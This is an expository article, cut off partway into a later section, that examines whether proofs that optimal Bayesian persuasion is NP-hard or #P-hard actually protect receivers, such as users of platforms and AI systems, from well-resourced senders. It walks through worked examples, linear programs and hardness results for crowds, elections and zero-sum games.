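# Whether Computational Hardness Limits Persuasion by Powerful Algorithmic Senders

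## The persuasion model and the argument that hardness protects receivers

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information to reveal. The sender knows the state of the world, and the receiver acts on what it learns. The sender cannot pay, threaten or overrule the receiver. Economists apply the model to advertising, lobbying, court cases and financial disclosure. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have also studied how much computation a sender needs to persuade well. For many versions of the model, they have proved that if certain standard conjectures hold, no fast algorithm finds the best way to persuade.

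These proofs matter for online platforms and AI systems, which often know far more than the people they advise and which run on very large computers. If no computer can feasibly find the best way to persuade, those people might be safer than this imbalance suggests. Whether they are depends on exactly what the proofs rule out.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with an example in which a prosecutor, the sender, tries to persuade a judge, the receiver, to convict a defendant who is either guilty or innocent. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with the same prior probability of guilt. *Bayesian Persuasion* sets it at 0.3, while *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi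 and Xu, 2016) uses 1/3, which makes the arithmetic easier.

If the judge learns nothing, the judge always acquits, because the defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts the guilty third. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. Among 300 defendants, 100 of them guilty, it reports "guilty" for those 100 and for 100 of the 200 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so after a "guilty" report the judge puts the chance of guilt at one half and is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. By convention the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, so the judge convicts. The probability of conviction is therefore 2/3, although the judge knows that two thirds of the defendants are innocent. Without the convention,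 the prosecutor would report "guilty" for slightly under half of the innocent and win slightly under 2/3 of the cases. With the original prior of 0.3, the investigation reports "guilty" for 3/7 of the innocent, and the judge convicts 60 percent of the time.

The prosecutor's rule is a signaling scheme, which maps each state of the world to a probability distribution over messages. The sender fixes the scheme in advance, and the receiver knows it. The receiver's belief after a message is the posterior belief. Here the posterior probability of guilt is 1/2 after "guilty" and 0 after "innocent". Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average to the prior. The judge believes 1/2 two-thirds of the time and 0 one-third of the time, which averages to the prior of 1/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender can produce any distribution of posteriors with the right average, so the sender's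 problem can be solved geometrically. The graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and at 1 from there on. The best expected payoff the prosecutor can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve lying on or above that graph. For beliefs up to 1/2 that curve is a straight line rising from 0 to 1, so its height at 1/3 is 2/3. This is easy to draw with two states, but with a million states the beliefs fill a space of almost a million dimensions.

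The persuasion model relies on commitment, the assumption that the sender cannot depart from the scheme after learning the state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law then requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. A prosecutor free to say anything would always claim guilt, so the judge would ignore the claims. In slides on a laboratory experiment, Frechette (2017) compares the model with two older ones in which the sender has no commitment. In cheap talk the sender can make unverifiable claims, while in disclosure the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. The experiment connects the three models. The sender chooses a strategy that the receiver sees, then learns the state and may secretly revise the strategy, but the original strategy determines the message with some probability. When that probability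 is 1 and messages are unverifiable, the game is Bayesian persuasion.

Dughmi and Xu give the usual defence of the commitment assumption, that a sender who deals with receivers repeatedly must maintain a reputation for credibility. A platform that applies one ranking rule to millions of users perhaps fits this better than a prosecutor does, if users can learn the rule from experience. The model leaves out lies about the scheme itself, flattery and emotional pressure, so a proof that persuasion in the model's sense is hard to optimise is not evidence that those are hard too.

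The sender can use any messages but loses nothing by sending only recommended actions, such as "convict" and "acquit" instead of "guilty" and "innocent". This is because the sender can merge any two messages that lead the receiver to the same action, and the receiver will still take that action. A scheme is persuasive if, for each recommendation, the receiver's expected payoff from obeying is at least as high as from any other action. The optimal value is the highest expected payoff the sender can get from a persuasive scheme, which is 2/3 for the prosecutor.

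With several receivers, the sender also chooses between a public signal, which all of them see, and private signals, which go to each receiver separately and may differ. Xu and Dughmi's *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* gives the example of an academic adviser who writes to two fellowship programmes about a student. One third of the adviser's students are excellent. A programme gains slightly more than 1 by funding an excellent student and loses 1 by funding an average one, and the adviser wants the student to get at least one award. If both programmes must see the same letter, the adviser's problem is the same as the prosecutor's, and the adviser succeeds 2/3 of the time. With private letters, the adviser can write "strong" to both programmes for an excellent student and to one programme, picked at random, for an average student. A student with a "strong" letter is still equally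 likely to be excellent or average, so each programme that receives one makes the award, and every student gets funded.

### The linear program and why it explodes

Finding the best persuasive scheme is a linear program, that is, the problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. In the courtroom let x be the probability of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty and y the same probability when the defendant is innocent:

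```
maximise    (1/3)x + (2/3)y
subject to  (1/3)x ≥ (2/3)y              (obey "convict")
            (2/3)(1 − y) ≥ (1/3)(1 − x)  (obey "acquit")
            0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  0 ≤ y ≤ 1
```

The first constraint requires y ≤ x/2, so the objective is at most 2x/3. This bound is largest at x = 1, which gives y = 1/2 and a value of 2/3, as before.

Dughmi and Xu write the general version for one receiver in the same form. Let λ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, let φ(θ,a) be the probability of recommending action a in that state, and let s(θ,a) and r(θ,a) be the payoffs of sender and receiver:

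```
maximise    Σθ Σa λ(θ) φ(θ,a) s(θ,a)
subject to  Σθ λ(θ) φ(θ,a) r(θ,a) ≥ Σθ λ(θ) φ(θ,a) r(θ,b)   for all actions a, b
            Σa φ(θ,a) = 1                                    for every state θ
            φ(θ,a) ≥ 0                                       for every θ and a
```

The sender's linear program has one unknown for each pair of a state and an action. Computers quickly solve linear programs with millions of unknowns, so a sender facing few states has no computational difficulty.

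Difficulties arise when a state combines many parts. In Dughmi and Xu's second example, a financial adviser makes a recommendation to an investor choosing between two stocks. Each stock's short-term return is independently low, moderate or high with equal probability, and these returns are worth 0, slightly more than 1, and 2. A moderate stock has a long-term return of 1, and the others return 0. The investor cares about the short-term return, while the adviser cares about the long-term return. If the adviser reveals everything or nothing, the expected long-term return is 1/3. The best scheme recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise picks a stock at random, which raises the expected return to 5/9. The investor follows the recommendation because, when exactly one stock is moderate, the other is equally likely to be low or high, so its average short-term return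 is 1, slightly less than the moderate stock's.

Two stocks of three types make nine states and eighteen unknowns. Twenty stocks make about 3.5 billion states and 70 billion unknowns. Fifty make more than 10^23 states, and no computer could store the resulting program. Yet the problem can still be described briefly by listing each stock's three types with their probabilities and payoffs. The number of message profiles grows in the same way. If a sender addresses n receivers who each choose between two actions, it can recommend one of the actions to any subset of them, which gives 2^n possible profiles. For 300 receivers, that is about 2 × 10^90 unknowns for each state.

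A large number of possible solutions does not by itself make a problem hard, though. A thousand medical graduates and a thousand hospitals can be paired in more ways than there are atoms in the known universe, yet a standard algorithm finds a stable matching in on the order of a million steps (a thousand squared). It uses the structure of the problem to avoid checking most of the possibilities. A sender may have a similar shortcut, since it doesn't need to write down the whole scheme. It only needs a procedure that takes the actual state and draws a message with the right probabilities. Ruling out such a shortcut requires a proof, and complexity theory, a branch of computer science, provides the tools.

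### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the input length n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, and is usually called efficient, if for some constants c and k it finishes every input of length n within c·n^k basic steps. Brute-force search typically takes exponential time, about 2^n steps. Quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) steps, lies between polynomial and exponential time.

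| Input length n | n² (polynomial) | n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^77 |
| 1,024 | about 1 million | 10^30 | 10^308 |

Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, a survey for non-specialists, explains why faster machines help so little when an algorithm's running time grows exponentially. Each doubling of speed lets a 2^n algorithm handle an input one unit longer, while a quadratic algorithm can handle an input about 1.4 times as long. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so a company with a billion times a laptop's computing power could brute-force a problem with only about thirty more parts than the laptop could.

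NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To prove that a persuasion problem is NP-hard, a researcher uses a reduction, which is a fast procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem, such as the friendship problem, into a persuasion problem whose solution reveals the answer to the original. A fast algorithm for persuasion would then also solve tens of thousands of problems for which decades of research have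 found no fast algorithm.

All of this assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. The conjecture was still open in December 2026, and according to Computational Complexity, AI was unlikely to settle it soon, despite the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

#P-hardness concerns counting. The task is to say exactly how many solutions a problem has, where an NP problem calls only for one of them. Whoever can count the solutions knows whether the count is zero, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones, and researchers believe them to be considerably harder. Expected payoffs are sums over all the states, weighted by probability, which is why this kind of hardness turns up in persuasion. A standard #P-hard task is computing the permanent, a sum over a square table of numbers that resembles the determinant but without the minus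 signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications computes the permanent. The theorem is about circuits of that kind only. It does not show that ordinary programs need more than polynomial time, so #P-hardness too remains evidence that rests on a conjecture.

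Some persuasion problems have quasi-polynomial algorithms. These problems are probably not NP-hard, because if one of them were, everything in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few researchers believe. To argue that they have no polynomial-time algorithm, theorists relied on a further conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi stated in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each on three variables, can all be true at once. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a new algorithm. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, gives the algorithm's running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) times a polynomial.

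Results that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, though perhaps not permanently. The new running time is still far above any polynomial, so the status of P ≠ NP is unchanged. The running time is also compatible with a weaker conjecture, for instance that 3-SAT takes about 2^(n^0.99) steps, and many of the same arguments would yield bounds almost as strong from that conjecture. The algorithm also does not help much at ordinary sizes. With base-2 logarithms, and with the constant hidden in the O set to one, the exponent for a formula of 65,536 variables is still 65,536, no better than trying every assignment.

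NP-hardness and #P-hardness usually describe the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but not one that is fast on most instances. Average-case hardness is stronger. It means that no fast algorithm solves typical instances from a stated distribution, and proofs of it are much rarer.

### What "close" means

A sender who cannot reach the optimal value may settle for less, and theorists measure the shortfall in several ways. A multiplicative guarantee secures at least a given fraction of the optimum. For one class of problems, Dughmi and Xu have a simple scheme that secures at least 1 − 1/e of it, about 63 percent. With that guarantee, a prosecutor who could win at most 67 percent of cases would win at least 42 percent. An additive guarantee limits the shortfall to a fixed amount, so with a guarantee of 0.05 the same prosecutor would win at least about 62 percent.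 The difference matters most when the optimum is small. If the best scheme yields only 0.04, an additive guarantee of 0.05 is worthless, because a payoff of zero satisfies it, while the 63 percent guarantee still secures 0.025.

An approximation scheme is a family of algorithms that come as close to the optimum as desired but take longer the closer they come. If the running time is n^(1/ε) for input size n and error ε, it is polynomial in n for each fixed ε, but reducing the error to one percent takes n^100 steps. A fully polynomial approximation scheme avoids this because its running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

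Bi-criteria guarantees give up a little of both the sender's payoff and the scheme's persuasiveness. They use epsilon-persuasive schemes, under which a receiver could gain at most a small amount, epsilon, by disobeying a recommendation. Dughmi and Xu compare such schemes with the best exactly persuasive scheme, which can make the sender's result look better than it is. Suppose the judge follows any recommendation unless disobeying it would raise the judge's expected payoff by more than 0.1. The judge will then convict when the chance of guilt is as low as 45 percent, so the prosecutor can report "guilty" for 61 percent of the innocent. The conviction rate rises to 74 percent, compared with 67 percent under the best exactly persuasive scheme. The extra seven points come from the judge's tolerance. A bi-criteria guarantee is useful to a sender only if real receivers are that tolerant, which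 is an empirical question.

### The protection argument

The idea that intractability limits what can happen in the world predates the study of persuasion algorithms. It comes from equilibrium theory, in which economists predict that players of a game, or traders in a market, will settle into a state that nobody wants to leave. The computer scientist Kamal Jain objected that if your laptop cannot find the equilibrium, the market cannot find it either. Daskalakis (2017) cites the remark in slides discussing how long markets take to reach equilibrium, and Xu and Dughmi cite it among their reasons for studying persuasion through algorithms. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argued that a market is a kind of computation carried out by many people at once. If the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find an equilibrium,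 they reasoned, people cannot be expected to reach it, and theorists should not treat it as a prediction. Papadimitriou made the same point to Communications of the ACM.

Applied to persuasion, the reasoning has obvious appeal. The prosecutor's 2/3 is a forecast too: it is what a sender gets who has found the best scheme. Where the best scheme is intractable, no sender will find it, however much hardware it buys, and the power that the theory attributes to senders is partly fictitious. On this view receivers have a defence that costs them nothing and that no sender can buy its way past. Spelled out, the protection argument has four premises:

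1. The sender cannot compute the best scheme efficiently.
2. The hard cases are those that senders meet, and large computers do not escape them.
3. A sender without the best scheme gets much less.
4. What the sender loses, the receiver keeps.

Proofs of NP-hardness and #P-hardness bear on premise 1 only for particular versions of the model. The premise is false in the courtroom example, where the linear program can be solved in a few lines of algebra. It could hold only where states or message profiles are combinations of many parts. Recommendation systems and advertising exchanges seem to fit this description because they involve many products and people.

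Premise 2 applies the mathematical result to practice. Roughgarden supports it by calculating that each doubling of computing power adds one unit to the input size that can be handled, so even a billionfold advantage adds only about thirty units. But that calculation holds for brute-force search on inputs that really are hard, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often a sender encounters such inputs.

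Premise 3 is the premise most weakened when the argument moves from markets to senders. If hardness keeps a market from reaching equilibrium, the forecast fails, which is all Jain's objection needed. A sender that misses the optimum still uses some scheme and gets that scheme's payoff. The examples give the premise some support, since a prosecutor who reveals everything wins half as often as the optimal one, and a financial adviser who does so gets 1/3 instead of 5/9. But there may be other schemes that are easy to compute and nearly optimal, and a proof that the exact optimum is hard to find does not rule them out. Supporting the premise requires a proof that even coming close is hard, and then it matters a good deal whether "close" is multiplicative, additive or bi-criteria.

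Only premise 4 connects the argument to protecting receivers. In the linear program, the sender's payoff s and the receiver's payoff r are separate functions with no required relationship, and r enters only through the constraint that obeying must be no worse than disobeying. A sender may fall short of the optimal value by revealing either more or less than the best scheme would.

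## What has been proved hard

Premise 1 of the protection argument is that the sender cannot compute the best scheme efficiently. Theorists have proved hardness results for four settings: one receiver who chooses among many different options, a crowd that hears one public message, an electorate, and two opponents in a game. The results differ greatly in strength. With the single receiver, the sender cannot calculate the best scheme's exact value but may still be able to use the scheme. With the electorate, the sender may be unable to tell an election it could certainly win from one it cannot win at all.

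### One receiver with many different options

In the example of the financial adviser, both stocks had the same three possible types with the same probabilities. When all the options are alike in this way, Dughmi and Xu show how to find and run the best scheme in polynomial time. They also show that computing the optimal value becomes #P-hard when each option can have its own types, probabilities and payoffs, even if the options are still independent. The problem is hard even though its description is short, since a thousand options with two types each need only a few thousand numbers. The result surprised them because a closely related problem in auction theory stays easy when the bidders differ.

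The proof starts from a counting problem. The Khintchine constant of a list of numbers is the average absolute value of the total when a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract each number. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the absolute value is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the constant is 3. A list of n numbers has 2^n patterns of plus and minus, and computing the constant exactly is #P-hard.

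Each pattern of signs can stand for a state in which every option is one of two types. Suppose the sender has two messages and must use each half the time. On a suitable measure of success, the best scheme announces whether the total is positive or negative, and its average score gives the Khintchine constant. Dughmi and Xu link this to ordinary persuasion through a problem with one safe option and n risky ones. The safe option is worth a little to the sender and nothing to the receiver, and on the risky options one party's gain is the other's loss. Anyone who could compute the optimal value of such problems could work out which pairs of messages are possible, and from that the Khintchine constant.

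The theorem concerns the exact value, but a sender needs only a message for the state that has occurred. In the two-message problem, the sender announces the sign of the total, which takes n additions, although nobody knows a fast way to compute the scheme's exact average score. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a sender could in general draw an optimal message for each state as it occurs, much as a seller can run the economist Roger Myerson's revenue-maximising auction on whatever bids arrive. Estimating the value is also much easier than computing it exactly. A million random sign patterns would typically give the Khintchine constant to within about a tenth of a percent. For a receiver who picks a single option, the #P-hardness result therefore gives premise 1 little support.

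### One public message to a crowd

The evidence is stronger when a sender must persuade many people with one message, as when a manager urges investors to back a project. Each receiver either acts or does not, and their payoff depends only on the state and their own choice. The sender's payoff is the share of receivers who act. The problem is hard even when the states are few enough to list one by one, because everyone hears the same message and so holds the same belief, and the sender has to find beliefs that lead many receivers to act at once.

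Xu and Dughmi proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the optimal value to within any constant factor, and the problem has no additive approximation scheme.

Their reduction starts from a graph, which is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). Each vertex is both a receiver and a state of the world, and all the states are equally likely. A receiver who acts gains 1/2 if the state is the receiver's own vertex, loses 1 if it is a neighbouring vertex, and loses 1/(4n) otherwise, where n is the number of vertices. Two neighbours will never both act on the same message, because each would have to consider their own vertex at least twice as likely as the other's. That is possible only if both vertices have probability zero, and then each receiver would lose by acting. The receivers who act on a message therefore form an independent set, a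 set of vertices with no edges between them.

In a small example, four receivers are arranged in a square, each a neighbour of the two beside it. One of the four acts if the sender reveals the state, and none act if it reveals nothing. The sender does better by announcing only which diagonal the state lies on. The two receivers on that diagonal then each expect to gain about 0.22 by acting, so two of the four always act. This scheme is equivalent to colouring the corners of the square with two colours so that no neighbours match, then announcing the colour of the state.

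Colouring large graphs is hard, even approximately. Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket proved that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of graph. In one kind, q colours are enough for almost all the vertices, and each colour covers almost 1/q of them. In the other, every independent set contains less than 1/q^(k+1) of the vertices. This holds for any whole number k ≥ 1 and any q ≥ 2^k + 1. With k = 1 and q = 3, the sender can move about a third of the crowd in the first case and less than a ninth in the second. With k = 2 and q = 10, the figures are about 10 percent and less than 0.1 percent.

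The result also applies to a sender who only draws a good message for each state as it arises. Anyone with a fast way to do that could run it on a few thousand random states and count how many receivers it tells to act, which is enough to distinguish a third from a ninth. This would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which researchers consider about as unlikely as P = NP. The ratio between the two cases can be arbitrarily large, but the gap that the proof guarantees is never more than two ninths of the crowd.

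Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, traces the hardness of public persuasion to receivers affecting one another's payoffs and to the difficulty of coordinating many receivers. Without externalities, only the second source remains. Xu shows that the best scheme can then be computed in polynomial time if the number of states stays fixed as the number of receivers grows. If receivers tolerate small losses, Xu gives an approximation scheme for a class of sender payoffs that includes the share of receivers who act, though no fully polynomial scheme covers that class unless P = NP.

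Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, showed that persuading n receivers with a public message is equivalent to persuading one receiver who makes n binary choices at once. They also proved that constant-factor approximation is NP-hard when the receiver picks a limited number of stocks from a long list, chooses the lines of an electricity grid, or plans a route through a network. The financial adviser's problem therefore becomes hard even to approximate when the client buys a portfolio instead of a single stock, at least if the returns on different stocks may depend on one another.

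### Winning an election

The sender's problem is harder still when the payoff depends on winning an election instead of on the number of people persuaded, because a candidate who falls one vote short gets nothing. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) studies a sender who wants one candidate to reach a fixed number of votes. Voters care about the state and about their own vote, and the sender addresses them all publicly. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the sender's best chance of winning to within any factor, even one that worsens as the electorate grows. This holds even with only two candidates, and also under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins. If the sender can write to each voter privately, the best scheme can be computed in polynomial time.

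The proof uses maximum k-subset intersection, the problem of deciding whether some k sets in a list have at least q elements in common. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo belong to Club 1, Ana, Ben and Dan to Club 2, and Cleo and Dan to Club 3. With k = 2 and q = 2, the question is whether any two clubs share at least two members. The answer is yes, because Clubs 1 and 2 share Ana and Ben.

To turn this into an election, suppose that the sender's candidate will appoint one of the four people to a post. The sender knows which one, and the voters consider all four equally likely. Voting for the rival is worth 0 to everyone. There are two kinds of voter:

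- Each club has one voter, who gains 1 by voting for the sender's candidate if the appointee belongs to the club and loses 16 otherwise. (The loss is the square of the number of people.)
- Each person has three fans, one for each club on the list. A fan gains 1 by voting for the candidate if that person gets the post and loses 1 otherwise. (For general q, the loss is 1/(q − 1).)

There are fifteen voters, and the candidate needs k plus q times the number of clubs, or 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 votes. Suppose the sender announces only whether the appointee is in the pair Ana and Ben or the pair Cleo and Dan. As before, indifferent voters side with the sender.

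| Voters | After "Ana or Ben" | After "Cleo or Dan" |
|---|---|---|
| Club 1 (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | 1 vote | 0 |
| Club 2 (Ana, Ben, Dan) | 1 vote | 0 |
| Club 3 (Cleo, Dan) | 0 | 1 vote |
| Fans of Ana and Ben | 6 votes | 0 |
| Fans of Cleo and Dan | 0 | 6 votes |
| Total | 8, the candidate wins | 7, the candidate loses |

The candidate wins half the time, and no scheme does better. Fans vote for the candidate only if their person has at least an even chance of the post, so at most two groups of fans can vote for the candidate at once. Those groups supply six votes, and the other two needed to win must come from clubs. A club's voter supports the candidate only if the chance that the appointee is from outside the club is at most 1 in 17. A winning message must therefore leave two people equally likely, and both must belong to the same two clubs. Only Ana and Ben qualify. If Ben leaves Club 2,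 no two clubs share two members, and the candidate's chance of winning falls from one half to zero.

The same construction works for any list of sets, and for long lists the question about shared members is NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the optimum would find a scheme with some chance of winning whenever one existed, which would answer the question.

But the reduction only separates a zero chance of winning from a positive one, and the positive chance can be very small. When k sets share q of the n elements, the proof guarantees a winning chance of q/n. If 96 more people who belong to no club become possible appointees, the question about the clubs is as hard as before, but the candidate's best chance drops from 50 percent to 2 percent. A sender who gave up would then lose only two percentage points. The theorem rules out every multiplicative guarantee, but it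 does not rule out an algorithm that always comes within a few percentage points of the best chance.

*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) removed this weakness. It represents each voter by an inequality that the public's belief satisfies if it leads that voter to choose the sender's candidate. To win k votes, the sender needs a belief that satisfies k inequalities at once. The paper shows that such a belief is hard to find even if each inequality may fail by a small amount, epsilon. This result alone would not have removed the weakness, because posteriors must average to the prior and a winning belief might arise only very rarely.

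The hard elections are built from 3-SAT, the problem about lists of logical conditions that underlies the exponential time hypothesis. The construction uses an imaginary interrogation of two witnesses in separate rooms. An examiner divides a formula's n variables into about √n groups and its conditions into about as many. The first witness receives a random group of variables and must give their values. The second receives a random group of conditions and must give values for every variable in them. The witnesses pass if the second's values satisfy all the conditions in the group and agree with the first's on any variables they share. If the formula is satisfiable, they can always pass. If it is not, then after some standard preparation of the formula they fail with at least a fixed probability, whatever strategy they agree on beforehand.

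In the election, some states stand for possible answers, so a belief about the state amounts to a strategy for the witnesses. Some voters support the candidate only if the belief is spread evenly over the questions, and others only if the answers are consistent. The paper adds masks, strings of bits that flip parts of the answers, so that winning beliefs are not rare. For every mask, some voters judge the answers after flipping. An answer that is wrong as it stands is right under some other mask, so the sender can sort all the states into one message per mask, and every message wins.

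The candidate therefore wins for certain if the formula is satisfiable. If it is not, no belief produces enough votes, even from voters who would accept a loss of epsilon. Because the candidate's best chance of winning is either 1 or 0, any useful approximation of it, multiplicative or additive, would show whether the formula is satisfiable. Castiglioni and colleagues conclude that finding a nearly optimal epsilon-persuasive scheme takes about N^(log N) steps for an election of size N, if the exponential time hypothesis is true. An algorithm in the same paper matches this quasi-polynomial bound up to lower-order factors. However, the proof of the lower bound requires epsilon to be less than 1/12,000 on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, whereas the tolerant judge in the earlier example accepted a loss of 0.1.

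The bound also needs a new assumption to replace the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI has refuted with the 3-SAT algorithm that *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, a formula with n variables becomes an election of size N = 2^√n, so 2^n steps for the formula correspond to N^(log N) steps for the election. If 3-SAT requires only 2^(n^c) steps, for some c below 1, the bound for the election becomes N raised to the power (log N)^(2c−1). With c = 0.99, the inner exponent is 0.98 instead of 1, which hardly changes the result. The bound stays above every polynomial as long as c is more than one half, and the new algorithm is much slower than that threshold.

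### Two receivers who play against each other

Unlike the voters in these models, opponents in a game affect one another's payoffs. The simplest case is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The sender knows the true payoffs and makes a public announcement. Both players update their beliefs and play the equilibrium of the game as they now see it. The sender wants to maximize one player's payoff.

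Dughmi (2014), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best scheme for choosing what to announce to the players of a zero-sum game. The proof assumes the planted clique conjecture, an average-case assumption that no fast algorithm can find a group of mutually linked nodes hidden in a random network. Dughmi gives the example of an attacker and a defender on a network where one node, the state, is vulnerable. The attacker picks a node and scores 1 if it is linked to the vulnerable one. The defender also picks a node and reduces the attacker's score if it is the attacked node or the vulnerable one. Dughmi chose zero-sum games because their equilibria are easy to compute. Anyone can work out how the players will respond to an announcement, so any hardness must lie in choosing what to announce. For games with the payoffs written out in full, it remained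 open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could come close to the best scheme.

Two papers from late 2015 took up that question. Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, proved that there is no fully polynomial additive approximation scheme unless P = NP. Their result needs no average-case assumption, but the reduction works with differences of only 1/(2n^8) for a network of n nodes. For 100 nodes, that is 5 × 10^-17, a loss too small for any sender to notice.

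Their other theorem concerns errors of a fixed size and does rely on the planted clique conjecture. It uses a random network with enough hidden groups to include nearly every node. The sender's favoured player scores 1 by choosing a node linked to the state. The opponent has extra moves that take 18 points from this player whenever the public belief, or the player's own choice, is concentrated on too few nodes. A good announcement must therefore leave a large set of nodes possible, with nearly all of them linked to one another, which amounts to finding the hidden groups. Some scheme achieves 0.99, but a fast algorithm for finding one that achieves 0.97 would recover enough of the groups to contradict the conjecture.

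This gap is also small relative to the payoffs, which run from about −20 to 20 in the construction. A sender who reveals everything gets −18, but one who says nothing gets about 0.5. The size of the game is another reason for caution, because the opponent has more than n^300,000 extra moves. That number is polynomial in n, so the proof is valid, but nobody plays a game that large. A more efficient proof might need far fewer moves.

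*Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2015) reached a similar conclusion. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, it showed that coming within some fixed additive error takes quasi-polynomial time. The proof also divides the variables of a formula into groups of about √n, so the same calculation shows how much of the result would survive under a weaker conjecture. At the time, Rubinstein called the hypothesis more believable than the planted clique conjecture because it requires only that some instances be hard. Since the refutation, of the two results, only the one that assumes the planted clique conjecture still stands as stated. Rubinstein also proved that approximating within some constant factor is NP-hard. That proof uses both positive and negative payoffs, and Rubinstein concedes that this makes ratios a doubtful measure, since subtracting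 a constant from every payoff can turn a tiny difference into an infinite ratio.

The same paper has a theorem about a sender who lies by announcing one scheme and secretly using another, while both players believe the announcement. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to come within 1 − 2^(−n) of the best such deception, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee practically nothing. But in Rubinstein's own example, a mechanic promises to report any fault in a used car and then, to help the seller, always reports excellent condition. The best lie in this example requires no computation, so the theorem does not protect a buyer who trusts the mechanic.

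Hardness can also prevent a sender from improving on the worst-case guarantee of full disclosure. Bhaskar and colleagues consider a sender, such as a navigation service, that wants to shorten the average journey of drivers who slow one another down. When delays grow linearly with traffic, it is NP-hard to guarantee an average journey time below 4/3 of the best that any public scheme can achieve. Telling drivers everything already guarantees 4/3, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

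### The results and their assumptions

Premise 1 is well supported for public messages to crowds and electorates, where hardness follows from assuming only that P ≠ NP. The support is weaker when a single receiver makes a single choice, because only computing the exact value is known to be hard in that case.

| Setting | Result | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One receiver, independent options that differ | Computing the exact optimal value is #P-hard | #P-hard problems have no fast algorithm (follows from P ≠ NP) | Dughmi and Xu |
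| Public message, sender wants as many as possible to act | No constant-factor approximation and no additive approximation scheme | P ≠ NP | Xu and Dughmi |
| One receiver who chooses a combination of items | No constant-factor approximation | P ≠ NP | Fujii and Sakaue |
| Public message to voters | No approximation within any factor | P ≠ NP | Castiglioni and colleagues, 2019 |
| Public message to voters who tolerate a very small loss | Any approximation takes quasi-polynomial time | Exponential time hypothesis (refuted in October 2026) | Castiglioni and colleagues, 2020 |
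| Zero-sum game, exact optimum | No polynomial-time algorithm | Planted clique conjecture | Dughmi |
| Zero-sum game, very small additive error | No fully polynomial approximation scheme | P ≠ NP | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Zero-sum game, fixed additive error | No polynomial-time algorithm below a certain error | Planted clique conjecture | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Zero-sum game, fixed additive error | Quasi-polynomial time needed below a certain error | Exponential time hypothesis (refuted in October 2026) | Rubinstein |
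| Zero-sum game, sender lies about the scheme | No useful additive guarantee | P ≠ NP | Rubinstein |
| Drivers on a road network, linear delays | No guarantee better than 4/3 of the optimum | P ≠ NP | Bhaskar and colleagues |

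## What worst-case hardness says about real cases and large computers

Premise 2 of the protection argument is that senders meet the hard cases and that large computers do not overcome them. The hardness theorems for crowds and electorates do not establish this by themselves. They show that if P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some instances of these problems. They do not show which instances those are, how large an instance must be before the failure matters, how often a real sender meets one, or whether P ≠ NP is true.

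### Where hard instances come from

Instances that are hard for one algorithm may be easy for another, so a sender can run twenty methods and keep the best scheme any of them finds. The twenty together still count as one fast algorithm, so if P ≠ NP they must fail on some instances, but perhaps only on ones that no sender would meet.

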